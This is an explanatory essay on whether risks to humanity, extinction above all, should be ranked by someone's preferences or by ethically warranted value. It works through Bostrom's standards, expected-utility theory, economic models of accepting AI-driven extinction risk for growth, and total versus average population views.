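# Preferences or ethics: choosing the standard of value by which risks to humanity are ranked

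## What has to be settled before risks can be ranked

A ranking of risks orders possible disasters by seriousness, so that a government, charity or individual can decide which to work on first. It requires a probability for each disaster and a measure of how bad it would be. Philosophers distinguish two sources for that measure: what a particular person or group actually prefers, and what outcomes are worth ethically, whatever anyone prefers. Rankings based on these two sources can put the same dangers in opposite orders. Human extinction is the hardest case, because much of what it might destroy lies in a future that living people may care very little about.

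In a smaller case, whether coal mining in the United States became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on the measure. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, took this example from the risk analysts Crouch and Wilson. Mining had become much less risky per ton of coal but slightly riskier per employee. Official figures support this. The deaths and headcounts below come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, published by the US mine-safety regulator, MSHA. The tonnage comes from *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*, a table from the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

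| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Coal mined (million short tons) | 560.4 | 612.7 | +9% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

A rise of 35% is more than marginal, but it compares single years, which one bad accident can distort. Pooling 1949 to 1951 and 1969 to 1971 gives 1.43 and 1.53 deaths per thousand miners, a rise of about 7%, which is closer to Slovic's description. The two measures diverge because each miner produced 3.7 times as much coal in 1970 as in 1950. The spread of surface mining, from a quarter of output to 44%, probably contributed to that increase.

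Both ratios are correct, and more accident statistics would not settle which one is "the" risk of coal mining. A government that must obtain a given quantity of coal has reason to look at deaths per ton, while a union official has reason to look at deaths per miner. The two measures do not always conflict. By 1980 both had fallen far below their 1970 values, to 0.16 deaths per million tons and 0.53 per thousand miners (a headcount that by then included office workers). Before arguing over two measures, it is worth checking whether they disagree.

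Slovic argued from cases like this that danger is real but people construct "risk" socially, and that whoever controls its definition controls which solution looks rational. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review essay on Slovic's work, answered that ordinary people make many mistakes in thinking about risk and that sensible policy follows statistical evidence instead. Sunstein has a strong point about errors of probability, since someone who thinks a rare accident is common is wrong. But following statistical evidence would not settle the coal case, because the figures support two answers.

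### Probability and badness

In everyday speech, a risk is something unwelcome that may happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) also lists several technical meanings, including the probability of an unwanted event and its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. Risk analysts adopted the expectation value with an influential 1975 study of reactor safety. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other.

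Ranking risks by priority requires a judgement of how bad each would be, as well as how likely it is. A person is far more likely to catch a cold this winter than to die in a house fire, but would be foolish to spend more on avoiding the cold for that reason.

People usually measure the severity of an accident by the number of deaths, but other measures can rank the same risks differently. In an invented example, a heatwave and an epidemic each have a 1% chance of striking a city. The heatwave would kill 1,000 people who would otherwise have lived ten more years each, and the epidemic would kill 400 children who would otherwise have lived seventy more years each. With the same probabilities and victims, the heatwave is the greater risk when measured by expected deaths (10 to 4), but the epidemic is greater when measured by expected years of life lost (280 to 100).

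In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes how professional risk analysts try to avoid such judgements. They treat probabilities as objective frequencies or propensities and measure badness by some objective quantity, such as the number of deaths. Hansson doubts that this model captures everything essential about risk. It also still involves value judgements, since choosing the number of deaths as the measure means treating all deaths as equally bad and giving injuries no weight.

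How bad a risk is need not depend only on what happens to the victims. *A Scale of Risk* (Gardoni and Murphy, 2013) ranks a risk higher the larger its consequences, the greater its probability and the more culpable the people who create or maintain it. On this scale, a dam that might burst because of a company's negligence outranks an equally likely and equally deadly earthquake. Someone dividing up a budget for saving lives could object that a death in the flood is no worse than a death in the earthquake. Someone deciding which dangers a state has the strongest duty to its citizens to stop might accept the ranking. They disagree as much about what the ranking is for as about blame.

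A risk is a possible bad outcome together with its probability and its badness. The seriousness of the risk combines the two, usually by multiplying them. A *standard of evaluation* is the rule that determines how bad an outcome is.

### Bostrom's two standards

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. He observes that any risk is a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, so how serious it is, and even whether it counts as a risk, depends on an evaluation. Anyone who wants to rank risks must therefore first specify the standard for evaluating them.

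Bostrom says there are several types of standard and describes two. One is a utility function representing a particular agent's preferences, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that their probability-weighted averages reproduce the agent's choices between gambles. He thinks this may be appropriate for someone whose duty is to support a particular decision maker. The other is "an ethically warranted assignment of value to various possible outcomes", which he considers more relevant to what our priorities in reducing risk ought to be. The first can be called a *preference standard* and the second a *normative standard*.

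Suppose a landowner by a river cares more about her orchard than about her tenants' cottages, and hires an engineer to rank the flood risks on her estate. If the engineer works from her preferences, the orchard comes first. A visitor who objects that she ought to care more about the cottages is answering a different question, so his objection doesn't show that the engineer made a mistake. The landowner's choices and testimony are evidence of whether the engineer has misstated her preferences, but they have no bearing on whether cottages deserve more weight than orchards, which is what the visitor's ranking depends on.

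Societies spend much more to rescue identified people in danger, such as trapped miners, than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can name in advance. Hansson points out that this is hard to defend ethically, since the suffering seems to be the same. An analyst who infers a society's preferences from its spending will reproduce this difference in the ranking, while one who asks how much priority the deaths deserve has to justify the difference or drop it.

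Bostrom's matching of standards to purposes works well for a private client and less well for a public one. A minister who asks for advice has her own preferences, but she also acts for other people, and an adviser who ranks threats by her preferences should not publish the result as a list of the gravest dangers to the country. Bostrom applies the normative, or ethical, standard to our individual priorities as well as society's. An individual can also ask what she ought to worry about, and her preferences alone don't settle that question.

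Bostrom ranks risks by the normative standard, in a deliberately simplified form that counts a life the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. He does not claim to settle the theoretical disputes behind this standard. He classes every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, but he does not make extinction bad by definition, since he allows that some extinctions would be relatively benign on some theories of value. The other half of his definition, the loss of humanity's potential for *desirable* development, is less neutral because applying it requires a prior view of what is desirable.

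### Preferred or warranted, shared or not

Bostrom's contrast is between what people prefer and what outcomes ethically warrant. It is easily mistaken for a contrast between the subjective and the objective, or between values that differ from one evaluator to another and values that are the same for everybody. The two distinctions are separate, and all four combinations are possible. The table illustrates them with a dam above a valley that has a school in it.

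| | Differs between evaluators | The same for every evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **What people in fact prefer** | A fish farmer most wants to save her stock; a shopkeeper most wants to save his shop. | Everyone in the valley would give up the new road, and nothing more, to have the dam repaired. |
| **What outcomes ethically warrant** | A father may rightly count his own daughter's death as worse than that of a neighbour's son; the neighbour may rightly do the reverse. | The death of any child in the school is equally bad, whoever is judging. |

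The father and the neighbour illustrate *agent-relative value*, ethical value that may properly differ from one evaluator to another. The equal badness of every child's death illustrates *agent-neutral value*. Philosophers dispute whether ethics contains any agent-relative value, but the bottom left cell is at least a coherent position. People who hold it claim that each parent is right to love his own child more, not just that he does.

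To tell the columns apart, one has to compare how people rank the same outcomes. The father and the neighbour could both say "I care most about my own child", but they disagree about which of two particular deaths is worse, so their values belong in the left column.

Confusing the distinctions leads to bad arguments. People who rank a danger differently are not necessarily just expressing preferences, since each may be giving it the weight that is ethically proper for someone in their position. Universal agreement also doesn't show that a ranking is warranted. Suppose everyone now alive were indifferent to what happens after the year 2300. A standard based on their preferences would give no weight to a disaster in 2301, but their agreement would not settle whether the people it would kill deserve weight.

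In the passage, Bostrom contrasts a particular agent's preferences (the top left cell) with an ethical valuation that, in the version he adopts, is the same for everybody (the bottom right cell). That serves his purpose, but it leaves out a person who accepts that the question is ethical and still thinks her own country or children may rightly count for more in her ranking.

### Two meanings of "impersonal"

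The word "impersonal" causes a similar confusion. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". "Impersonal" can mean that a value is the same for every evaluator, so that nobody gives extra weight to his own family or nation. It can also mean that an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for any particular person, so that happy lives count in its favour even if the people living them might never have existed. The opposite of "impersonal" in this second sense is a *person-affecting view*, on which outcomes matter through what they do to particular people, meaning here those who exist now or will exist anyway.

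A standard of value can be impersonal in two independent ways. It can give no one extra weight for their relation to the evaluator, and it can count people who may never exist. A health official might weigh all living people equally but give no weight to people whose existence is still an open question. For her, sudden extinction would be the death of everyone alive, with no further loss for the generations that never came. A patriarch might count all the descendants humanity could ever have but give his own line double weight. Bostrom's simplified theory is impersonal in both ways, and an objection to one feature does not apply to the other, so showing that parents may favour their children does not show that unborn generations count for nothing.

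### The choices, in order

Whoever ranks the risks must first decide what the ranking is for. A ranking meant to help a client get what they want should use the client's preferences as its standard, while one meant to identify which risks deserve attention needs a normative standard. Much of the later disagreement over a ranking comes from people who mistake one purpose for the other.

The next step is to decide whose standard to use. A preference standard requires choosing the agent whose preferences count, such as the minister or the electorate, or a company's directors or its workers. If the agent is a group, someone must also choose how to combine its members' preferences. A normative standard requires choosing an ethical theory and establishing whether that theory lets values differ between evaluators. If it does, the ranking must be labeled with the evaluator it is for.

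We also have to settle who counts. Neither of the coal ratios includes people harmed by smoke from burning coal. When a ranking includes extinction, the choice is wider because it covers people alive today, people who will exist whatever happens, and people who will exist only if no catastrophe occurs. On a preference standard, who counts is a factual question about whom the agent cares for, whereas on a normative standard the answer needs an argument.

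*Pure time preference* means giving a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a death a century from now counts for a little over a third as much as a death today. Doubt about whether a distant harm will happen belongs in the probability, and including it in the discount rate as well counts the same doubt twice.

The last thing to settle is how to treat risk itself. Multiplying probability by badness makes one certain death as serious as a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, if badness is proportional to the number killed. Some people would rank the chance of a million deaths higher. Bostrom shows that *maximin*, the more extreme rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, fails here. Nobody can bring the probability of extinction to zero, so the worst case of every action is extinction, and under maximin we should do whatever would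 be best if extinction were imminent. His own rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It ignores all differences between such outcomes, which is reasonable if an existential catastrophe is enormously worse than anything else that could go wrong. The case for ignoring those differences is much weaker for someone who counts only people now alive.

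## Ranking risks by one decision maker's preferences

A preference standard needs a number for each outcome that can be multiplied by its probability, not just an order of preference. Almost everybody would prefer a disaster that kills 100 million people to one that kills all 8 billion, but an adviser who knows only this cannot tell which to work on first when the smaller disaster is a hundred times as likely. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to get such numbers from a person's choices between gambles alone.

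### How choices become numbers

The construction starts from axioms about an agent's preferences. Textbooks usually give four, three of which are completeness, transitivity and continuity. *Completeness* means that, given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if she prefers a flood to an earthquake and an earthquake to a war, she prefers the flood to the war. *Continuity* means that if she ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, she is indifferent between getting the middling one for certain and some gamble between the best and the worst.

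*Independence* means that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change her preference between them. If she prefers the flood to the earthquake, she should also prefer a coin toss between the flood and a drought to a coin toss between the earthquake and a drought, since the drought is equally likely in both. Critics reject this axiom more often than the others, because it rules out giving extra weight to a gamble's worst result just because it is the worst.

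The adviser can now build the scale, starting with 0 for "no disaster" and −1 for "extinction". To place 100 million deaths between them, she looks for the probability *p* at which her client is indifferent between 100 million deaths for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of extinction and otherwise no disaster. Economists call this comparison a *standard gamble*, and continuity guarantees that such a *p* exists. The gamble's expected utility is *p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −*p*, so 100 million deaths also gets the number −*p*.

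She repeats this for every other outcome. Independence then lets her replace each outcome in a gamble with the chance of extinction that the client finds equally bad. This reduces any gamble, however complicated, to a single equivalent probability of extinction, and the client prefers whichever gamble has the lower probability.

The choice of 0 and −1 was arbitrary. The adviser could multiply every number by the same positive constant, or add the same amount to all of them, and still predict every choice correctly. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C makes no sense, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, but a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 on either scale. Similarly, only ratios of differences between the adviser's numbers are meaningful. "Extinction is 20 times as bad as 100 million deaths" is therefore shorthand for saying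 that the drop from no disaster to extinction is 20 times the drop from no disaster to 100 million deaths.

The philosopher Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, distinguishes two views on which people should maximise an expected value. On the first, the values come from elsewhere, such as ethics, and the agent averages them. On the second, the values only represent a ranking of gambles that she already has. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are of the second kind. Calling extinction "twenty times as bad" as the certain deaths means that she would accept a 5% chance of extinction to avoid those deaths, but it does not explain why she should.

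### Three people who satisfy the axioms

Suppose a banker, an actuary and a historian each face the standard gamble between 100 million certain deaths and a chance of extinction. All three agree that a pandemic killing 100 million people has a 10% chance of happening this century. The table shows how likely extinction must be before each ranks it above the pandemic.

| | Indifferent when *p* is | Extinction is worse than 100 million deaths by a factor of | Extinction outranks the pandemic if its probability exceeds |
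|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 5% | 20 | 0.5% |
| Actuary | 1 in 80 | 80 | 0.125% |
| Historian | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |

If all three put the chance of extinction at 0.2%, the banker works on the pandemic and the other two work on extinction, even though they don't disagree about the facts.

The actuary's numbers are proportional to deaths, since 8 billion is 80 times 100 million. Each additional death matters less to the banker as the toll rises. The historian presumably cares about something besides the deaths of people now alive, perhaps everything that would have come after them, but one cannot infer her reasons from her utilities.

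All three satisfy the axioms, so we can't call any of them irrational on this evidence. The axioms do rule out inconsistent answers. Suppose the banker adds that 100 million deaths are exactly as bad as a 20% chance of a billion deaths, and that a billion deaths are exactly as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. Together, these answers imply that 100 million deaths are as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, but she has already said 5%. She has to change at least one answer, though the axioms don't determine which.

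The axioms also exclude anyone who would refuse every chance of extinction, however tiny, even to prevent 100 million deaths. Such a preference violates continuity, because no finite number is large enough to represent how much worse that person considers extinction. Following maxipok without exception would also violate continuity, because any gain in the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe would outweigh everything else. Bostrom denies that the rule is absolute, since he holds that morality has other ends too.

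### Trading prosperity against extinction

Few people can readily answer a question about 100 million deaths. Economists often start instead from the choices people make about money and their own safety, and extend the result to extinction.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses one planner's preferences to assess a technology that would raise the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everybody. The planner maximises the population's expected utility, with the utility of being dead set at zero. A standard gamble gives the highest acceptable risk, which is the chance of extinction at which the planner is indifferent between 2% growth for certain and a gamble that ends in either extinction or 10% growth.

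The acceptable risk depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. At any γ above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. Jones calculated the acceptable risk for three values of γ, the lowest just above 1.

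| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once, mortality unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The middle row can be checked by hand. Jones assumes a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. With today's consumption set to 1, utility at γ = 2 is 7 − 1/*c*, so a year of life gives utility of 6 now and never more than 7. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, which combines impatience, births and deaths. Total utility over all future years is 325 with ordinary growth and 341.7 with fast growth, and it would be only 350 with infinite consumption. The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

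The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because they add years instead of enriching the years people already have. Halving mortality along with 10% growth brings the total to about 458, and the acceptable risk to 29%. Greater concern for the future can strengthen this effect. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case at γ = 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stayed the same, but rose from 30.4% to 91.2% if mortality halved. Much of that increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In his simpler example, with a constant number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for it.

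People who share a utility function can still disagree about the gamble if their incomes differ. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile if growth divided by risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of the person's own consumption. At a 2% annual risk, that ratio is 5. With γ = 2, an American with average consumption values a year of life at 6 and would refuse the gamble, while an American with half that consumption values it at 2.5 and would accept. Anyone using this model as a preference standard therefore has to specify whose consumption it describes.

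In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI and considers how much an agent who cares only about her own life would spend to reduce the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to her, more than a year's GDP per person. In the main case, extinction has a 1% chance of occurring after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and γ is 2. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and it can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

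These sums are large for someone who gives no weight to future generations, but they do not imply that extinction is worse than other ways of dying. A selfish agent has as much reason to avoid a 1% chance of dying alone as a 1% chance of dying with everybody else. Jones acknowledges this about the earlier model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. By the same reasoning, 100 million deaths out of 8 billion are equivalent to a 1 in 80 chance of extinction, which is the actuary's answer. Because the model assumes this equivalence, it cannot be used to test whether people's preferences reflect it.

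### One person's curvature and humanity's tolerance of risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked a similar question, assuming 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate. Their planner would accept any immediate extinction risk short of certainty at a curvature of 0.7, up to 45% at 1, up to 0.28% at 1.5 and up to about 0.001% at 2.

At a curvature of 2, Jones's 4.9% is more than 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's figure. The gap comes from the utility each model assigns to death, not from the growth and discount rates, since putting Growiec and Prettner's rates into Jones's formula would raise his answer to about 8%. Jones sets the utility of death so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption at every curvature. Growiec and Prettner give zero utility to both death and a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that they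 set today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years' consumption, and almost no amount of growth could justify risking it. At a curvature of 1, the same assumption makes a year of life worth about 11 years' consumption, and the two models give broadly similar answers.

How much extinction risk an agent accepts depends both on curvature and on how she compares being alive with being dead. The best evidence for that comparison is what people give up for their own safety. No one gives up anything close to 47,000 years' income for one more year of life, so the 0.001% figure is poor evidence of anybody's preferences.

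Growiec and Prettner also advise treating their results with caution, for a reason that applies to Jones's models too. Economists usually estimate curvature from how individuals spread their own consumption over time and take risks with their own money. The models then use the same number to determine how much extinction risk humanity should tolerate. Growiec and Prettner point out that it is not obvious whether people's saving habits are a good guide to how cautious they are about extinction, or how to combine the preferences of people who differ.

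In the standard gamble, a person's choices about money determine one part of her utility function and her choices about extinction determine another, and no axiom connects the two parts. The historian could treat money as an agent with a curvature of 1 does and still refuse to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, however much growth it would bring.

Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary reason to expect people to be like her. A population can replace individuals who die at different times, but it cannot recover if everyone dies at once, so natural selection should favour more aversion to shared risks than to equally likely private ones. They respond that extra aversion to extinction would act like a higher discount rate, and that they tried several rates. But raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% at a curvature of 1 only reduces the acceptable risk from 45% to 34%, which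 is a small change compared with the difference between the banker and the historian.

### What people say when asked about extinction

Researchers can ask people about their attitudes to extinction instead of inferring them. Derek Parfit, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was the greater one. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history.

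Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested that expectation in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British universities. In the main experiment, participants compared a world without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of people and one in which it kills everybody. They ranked the three from best to worst, then judged whether the difference between the best and the middle outcome or between the middle and the worst was greater. In the basic version, only about 23% of those who ranked extinction worst thought that the difference between 80% and everybody dying was greater. Even so, 78% of respondents in a separate survey of 183 Americans said that humanity should prevent extinction.

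Other participants received altered versions. The share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they judged the final step to be the greater one, rose to a little under half when the victims were zebras, and by a similar amount when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It reached about half when participants were reminded to think about long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when they were told that survivors would go on to build a far better world. People seem to focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to the future.

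People who give the majority answer may still weigh extinction more heavily than its death toll, as translating the answers into standard gambles shows. If judgements of badness match choices between gambles, those who find extinction uniquely bad would accept less than a 50% chance of it to avoid the certain death of 80% of humanity. Someone who counts only deaths would accept up to 80%. A participant who would accept at most 60% gives extinction more weight than its death toll, but still gives the majority answer. The survey separates people only at 50%, so it cannot distinguish her from someone who counts only deaths.

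An adviser who wanted to rank risks by the public's preferences would also have to decide which version of the question reveals them. The reminder about long-term consequences added no new fact, but roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. A ranking based on first reactions will reflect what people overlooked, but to use considered answers instead, she needs a rule for how much prompting is fair, which she cannot derive from people's existing preferences.

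The promise of a better world is a different kind of change because it alters what extinction would prevent. Someone who changes her answer after reading it may still have the same values. The adviser should therefore ask people about extinction under several descriptions of the future, and keep those answers separate from their guesses about which future is likely. Another complication is that the participants judged how bad the outcomes were, which is closer to giving a moral opinion than stating a preference.

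### Can preferences add up to an ethical standard?

Everyone's preferences taken together may have more authority than one person's. The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a precise form in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each individual's preferences and the ranking made on behalf of society all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. From these assumptions he proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society also prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone does, at least one weight must be positive.

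By the last assumption, society's utility can depend only on the utilities of individuals. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes has an expected utility halfway between theirs, for each individual and for society. So when every individual's utility moves halfway from its value in one outcome to its value in the other, society's utility must also move halfway. Gambles with other odds work the same way, in proportion to the odds, and the only functions that behave like this for every mixture are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added.

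The theorem does not by itself take us from what people want to something close to utilitarianism, because it leaves the weights open and individual utilities have no common unit. Suppose we average the banker's and the historian's utilities, setting extinction at −1 and no disaster at 0 for both. Extinction then comes out about 40 times as bad as 100 million deaths. If we instead set 100 million deaths at −1 for both, extinction comes out about 500,000 times as bad, although neither has changed her mind about any gamble. Choosing between the two scales means deciding how strongly one person's concern compares with another's, which we cannot infer from their choices between gambles.

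Amartya Sen in the 1970s and John Weymark in a 1991 essay raised a different objection, that a utility function represents choices between gambles and need not measure how well someone's life goes. Suppose well-being has its own measure, and two cautious people each maximise the expected square root of their well-being. One policy would give them well-being of 100 and 0, and another would give them 36 each. The first policy produces more total well-being, 100 against 72. But their utilities are 10 and 0 under the first policy and 6 each under the second, so the second has the higher sum of utilities, 12 against 10. Harsanyi's proof is valid, but utilitarians care about well-being, and adding up utilities is not the same as adding up well-being.

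John Broome replied in *Weighing Goods* (1991) by questioning the independent measure, asking what makes it true that the first person's well-being is 100 and not 10. Our ordinary idea of an amount of well-being is vague, and Broome suggested that we might define it by how we weigh goods against one another when outcomes are uncertain. Utility would then measure well-being after all. He also used what is better for a person rather than what she prefers, since people sometimes prefer what is bad for them.

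The reply has some force against anyone who assumes a scale of well-being but cannot say where it comes from. But it does not show that ethics can be derived from preferences. Once the utilities represent what is better for people, the standard is already normative, because someone has to argue about what is better for them.

Extinction raises a problem that neither side of this debate solves. Harsanyi's sum covers a fixed list of people, but extinction changes who is on the list. A woman who would be born in 2200 if humanity survives has no preferences between gambles today, and she never will if humanity dies out. The people most affected by the difference between Parfit's two wars therefore contribute nothing to the sum.

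Living people can want there to be future generations, as the historian perhaps does, but then the future counts only as much as they care about it. Jones makes this explicit by adding a separate term for the welfare of future generations and setting it to zero in the main case. He acknowledges that choosing any other value raises complicated philosophical issues.

### Working for a client

These objections don't apply to using the preference standard for a private client. A philanthropist giving away her own money may ask which of five dangers best fits her concerns. Her adviser can put standard gambles to her, check her answers for consistency and correct her mistakes about probability. If she says 100 million deaths are as bad as a 5% chance of extinction, he may ask whether she has considered the generations that would never be born. If she has, he should use 5%, even if his own answer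 would be different.

Like the minister's adviser, he should not publish the result as a list of the gravest threats to humanity. A reader can test for this misuse by replacing the client with someone who has different preferences and keeping every probability the same. If the order changes but the title would stay the same, the author has presented one client's ranking as everyone's. Taking a single value of γ from studies of saving and investment and using it to state the risk that "society" would accept can mislead in the same way. This is harder to spot because no client is named.

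Growiec and Prettner see this as a practical problem because they expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems. They think these people's careers suggest unusually low aversion to existential risk. Humanity would then act as if it were far more willing to gamble than most people are. In their model, a company head with a curvature of 1 would accept a 30% risk of extinction for growth of 30% a year. The gamble would suit that person's preferences, but this gives the other 8 billion people exposed to it no reason to agree.

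## Ranking risks by their ethically warranted badness

People exposed to a gamble can reject a ranking that reflects only what the gambler wants. An ethical ranking is addressed to them too, so whoever draws it up has to defend the value it gives each outcome. Bostrom starts from four assumptions about human lives:

- A life usually has significant positive value.
- Value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
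- When a life takes place makes no difference to its value, if its quality and length are the same.
- Whether the person already exists makes no difference either.

Together, these assumptions amount to a simple version of the *total view*, which holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, including that of people who do not yet exist. Bostrom allows that one could relax them.

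He then describes each risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope is the size of the population at risk, which may be one person, a region, everyone alive or all future generations. Severity is how badly the disaster would affect them. The effect may be barely noticeable, endurable or *crushing*, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A broken leg is personal and endurable, while an earthquake that flattens a city is local and crushing. Existential risks are crushing for all future generations, so at any given probability they are the most serious. These categories rank risks but don't measure how much worse one is than another.

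### A billion years of lives

Bostrom estimates how many future lives an existential catastrophe could prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, each living about a century, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

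This is his most conservative figure, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them gives at least 10⁵² lives. Bostrom says that even if this larger figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His own numbers give 10³⁰. This error understates the value by a factor of ten billion but doesn't affect his conclusion, so objections are better aimed at his assumptions than at the exact numbers.

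Even on the smallest figure, extinction is 100 million times as bad as a pandemic that kills 100 million people. The banker, the actuary and the historian put that factor at 20, 80 and a million, respectively. If the pandemic has a 10% chance of happening, then with that smallest figure extinction outranks it at any probability above one in a billion.

This standard also changes how bad the pandemic itself is. If the pandemic made later extinction more likely by just one in 100 million, that increase would be as bad as all the deaths it caused. Bostrom similarly argues that the effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. So on this standard, the ranking of ordinary disasters depends largely on guesses about their remote effects, for which there is very little evidence.

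### Parfit's last step

Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone shows where the total view departs from most people's first reaction. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only these deaths count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as large as the step from the first war to the second. But the total view also counts the 10¹⁶ future lives that the second war prevents, which makes the second step more than a million times as large as the first.

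This reasoning assumes that the survivors of the first war recover. Suppose they have a probability *q* of regaining the long future that peace would have brought. The first war destroys a share 1 − *q* of that future's expected value, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining *q*. Killing the survivors is therefore the greater loss only if recovery is more likely than not. Someone who thinks that 80 million scattered survivors would probably never rebuild should consider the first war the greater loss, even if she agrees with Parfit about ethics.

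### Changing the assumptions

Two of the four assumptions are easy to vary. Pure time preference drops the assumption about timing, and at 1% a year it reduces 10¹⁶ lives to the equivalent of about a billion. A person-affecting view drops the assumption about prior existence, so what counts is mainly the deaths of people alive at the time.

Changing the assumption that value adds up has less obvious results. On the *average view*, only the average well-being of everyone who ever lives matters. If future people would be exactly as well off as that average, losing them makes the outcome no worse, however many there would have been. *Variable-value views* are a compromise. On these views, each extra happy life adds value, but less as the population grows. They resemble the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large.

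Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people who each have a well-being of 1. We can either raise everyone's well-being to 2 or create new people with a well-being of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if we create enough of them. On the average view, raising the existing people's well-being is better no matter how many people we could create, because adding new people would leave the average below 1.5.

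However, they argue that the two views may largely agree in practice, because the average includes animals and everyone who has ever lived. Suppose *N* beings exist whatever we do, with an average well-being of *c*, and we add *n* people with an average of *w*. The average rises by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *c*)/*N*, so adding twice as many people produces twice the improvement. The average view then behaves like a *critical-level view*, on which each life adds its well-being minus a fixed threshold, in this case *c*.

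A very conservative estimate of *N*, counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs, is 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Most of them were small and died young, so *c* may be close to zero. If we add these animals to the example and set their well-being at zero, creating a trillion people at 1.5 raises the average about 150 times as much as improving the lives of the ten billion. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people are also few compared with this background, so the average view ranks extinction about where the total view does.

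A defender of the average view could leave past animals out and count only beings that our actions might affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of improving the world as a whole. It can also lead two people with identical values and information to work against each other just because they act at different times. A defender could also give animals less weight for their smaller brains and shorter lives. That cuts the weighted number of mammals to about 2.3 × 10¹³, which is still thousands of times the present human population but far below 10¹⁶.

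The value of *c* is also open to doubt. If most beings in the universe belong to flourishing alien civilisations, human survival could lower the average, which would make extinction an improvement. It seems absurd that our reasons to prevent extinction should depend on aliens or long-dead mice. This counts against the average view, but it doesn't help someone who adopted that view to avoid Bostrom's arithmetic.

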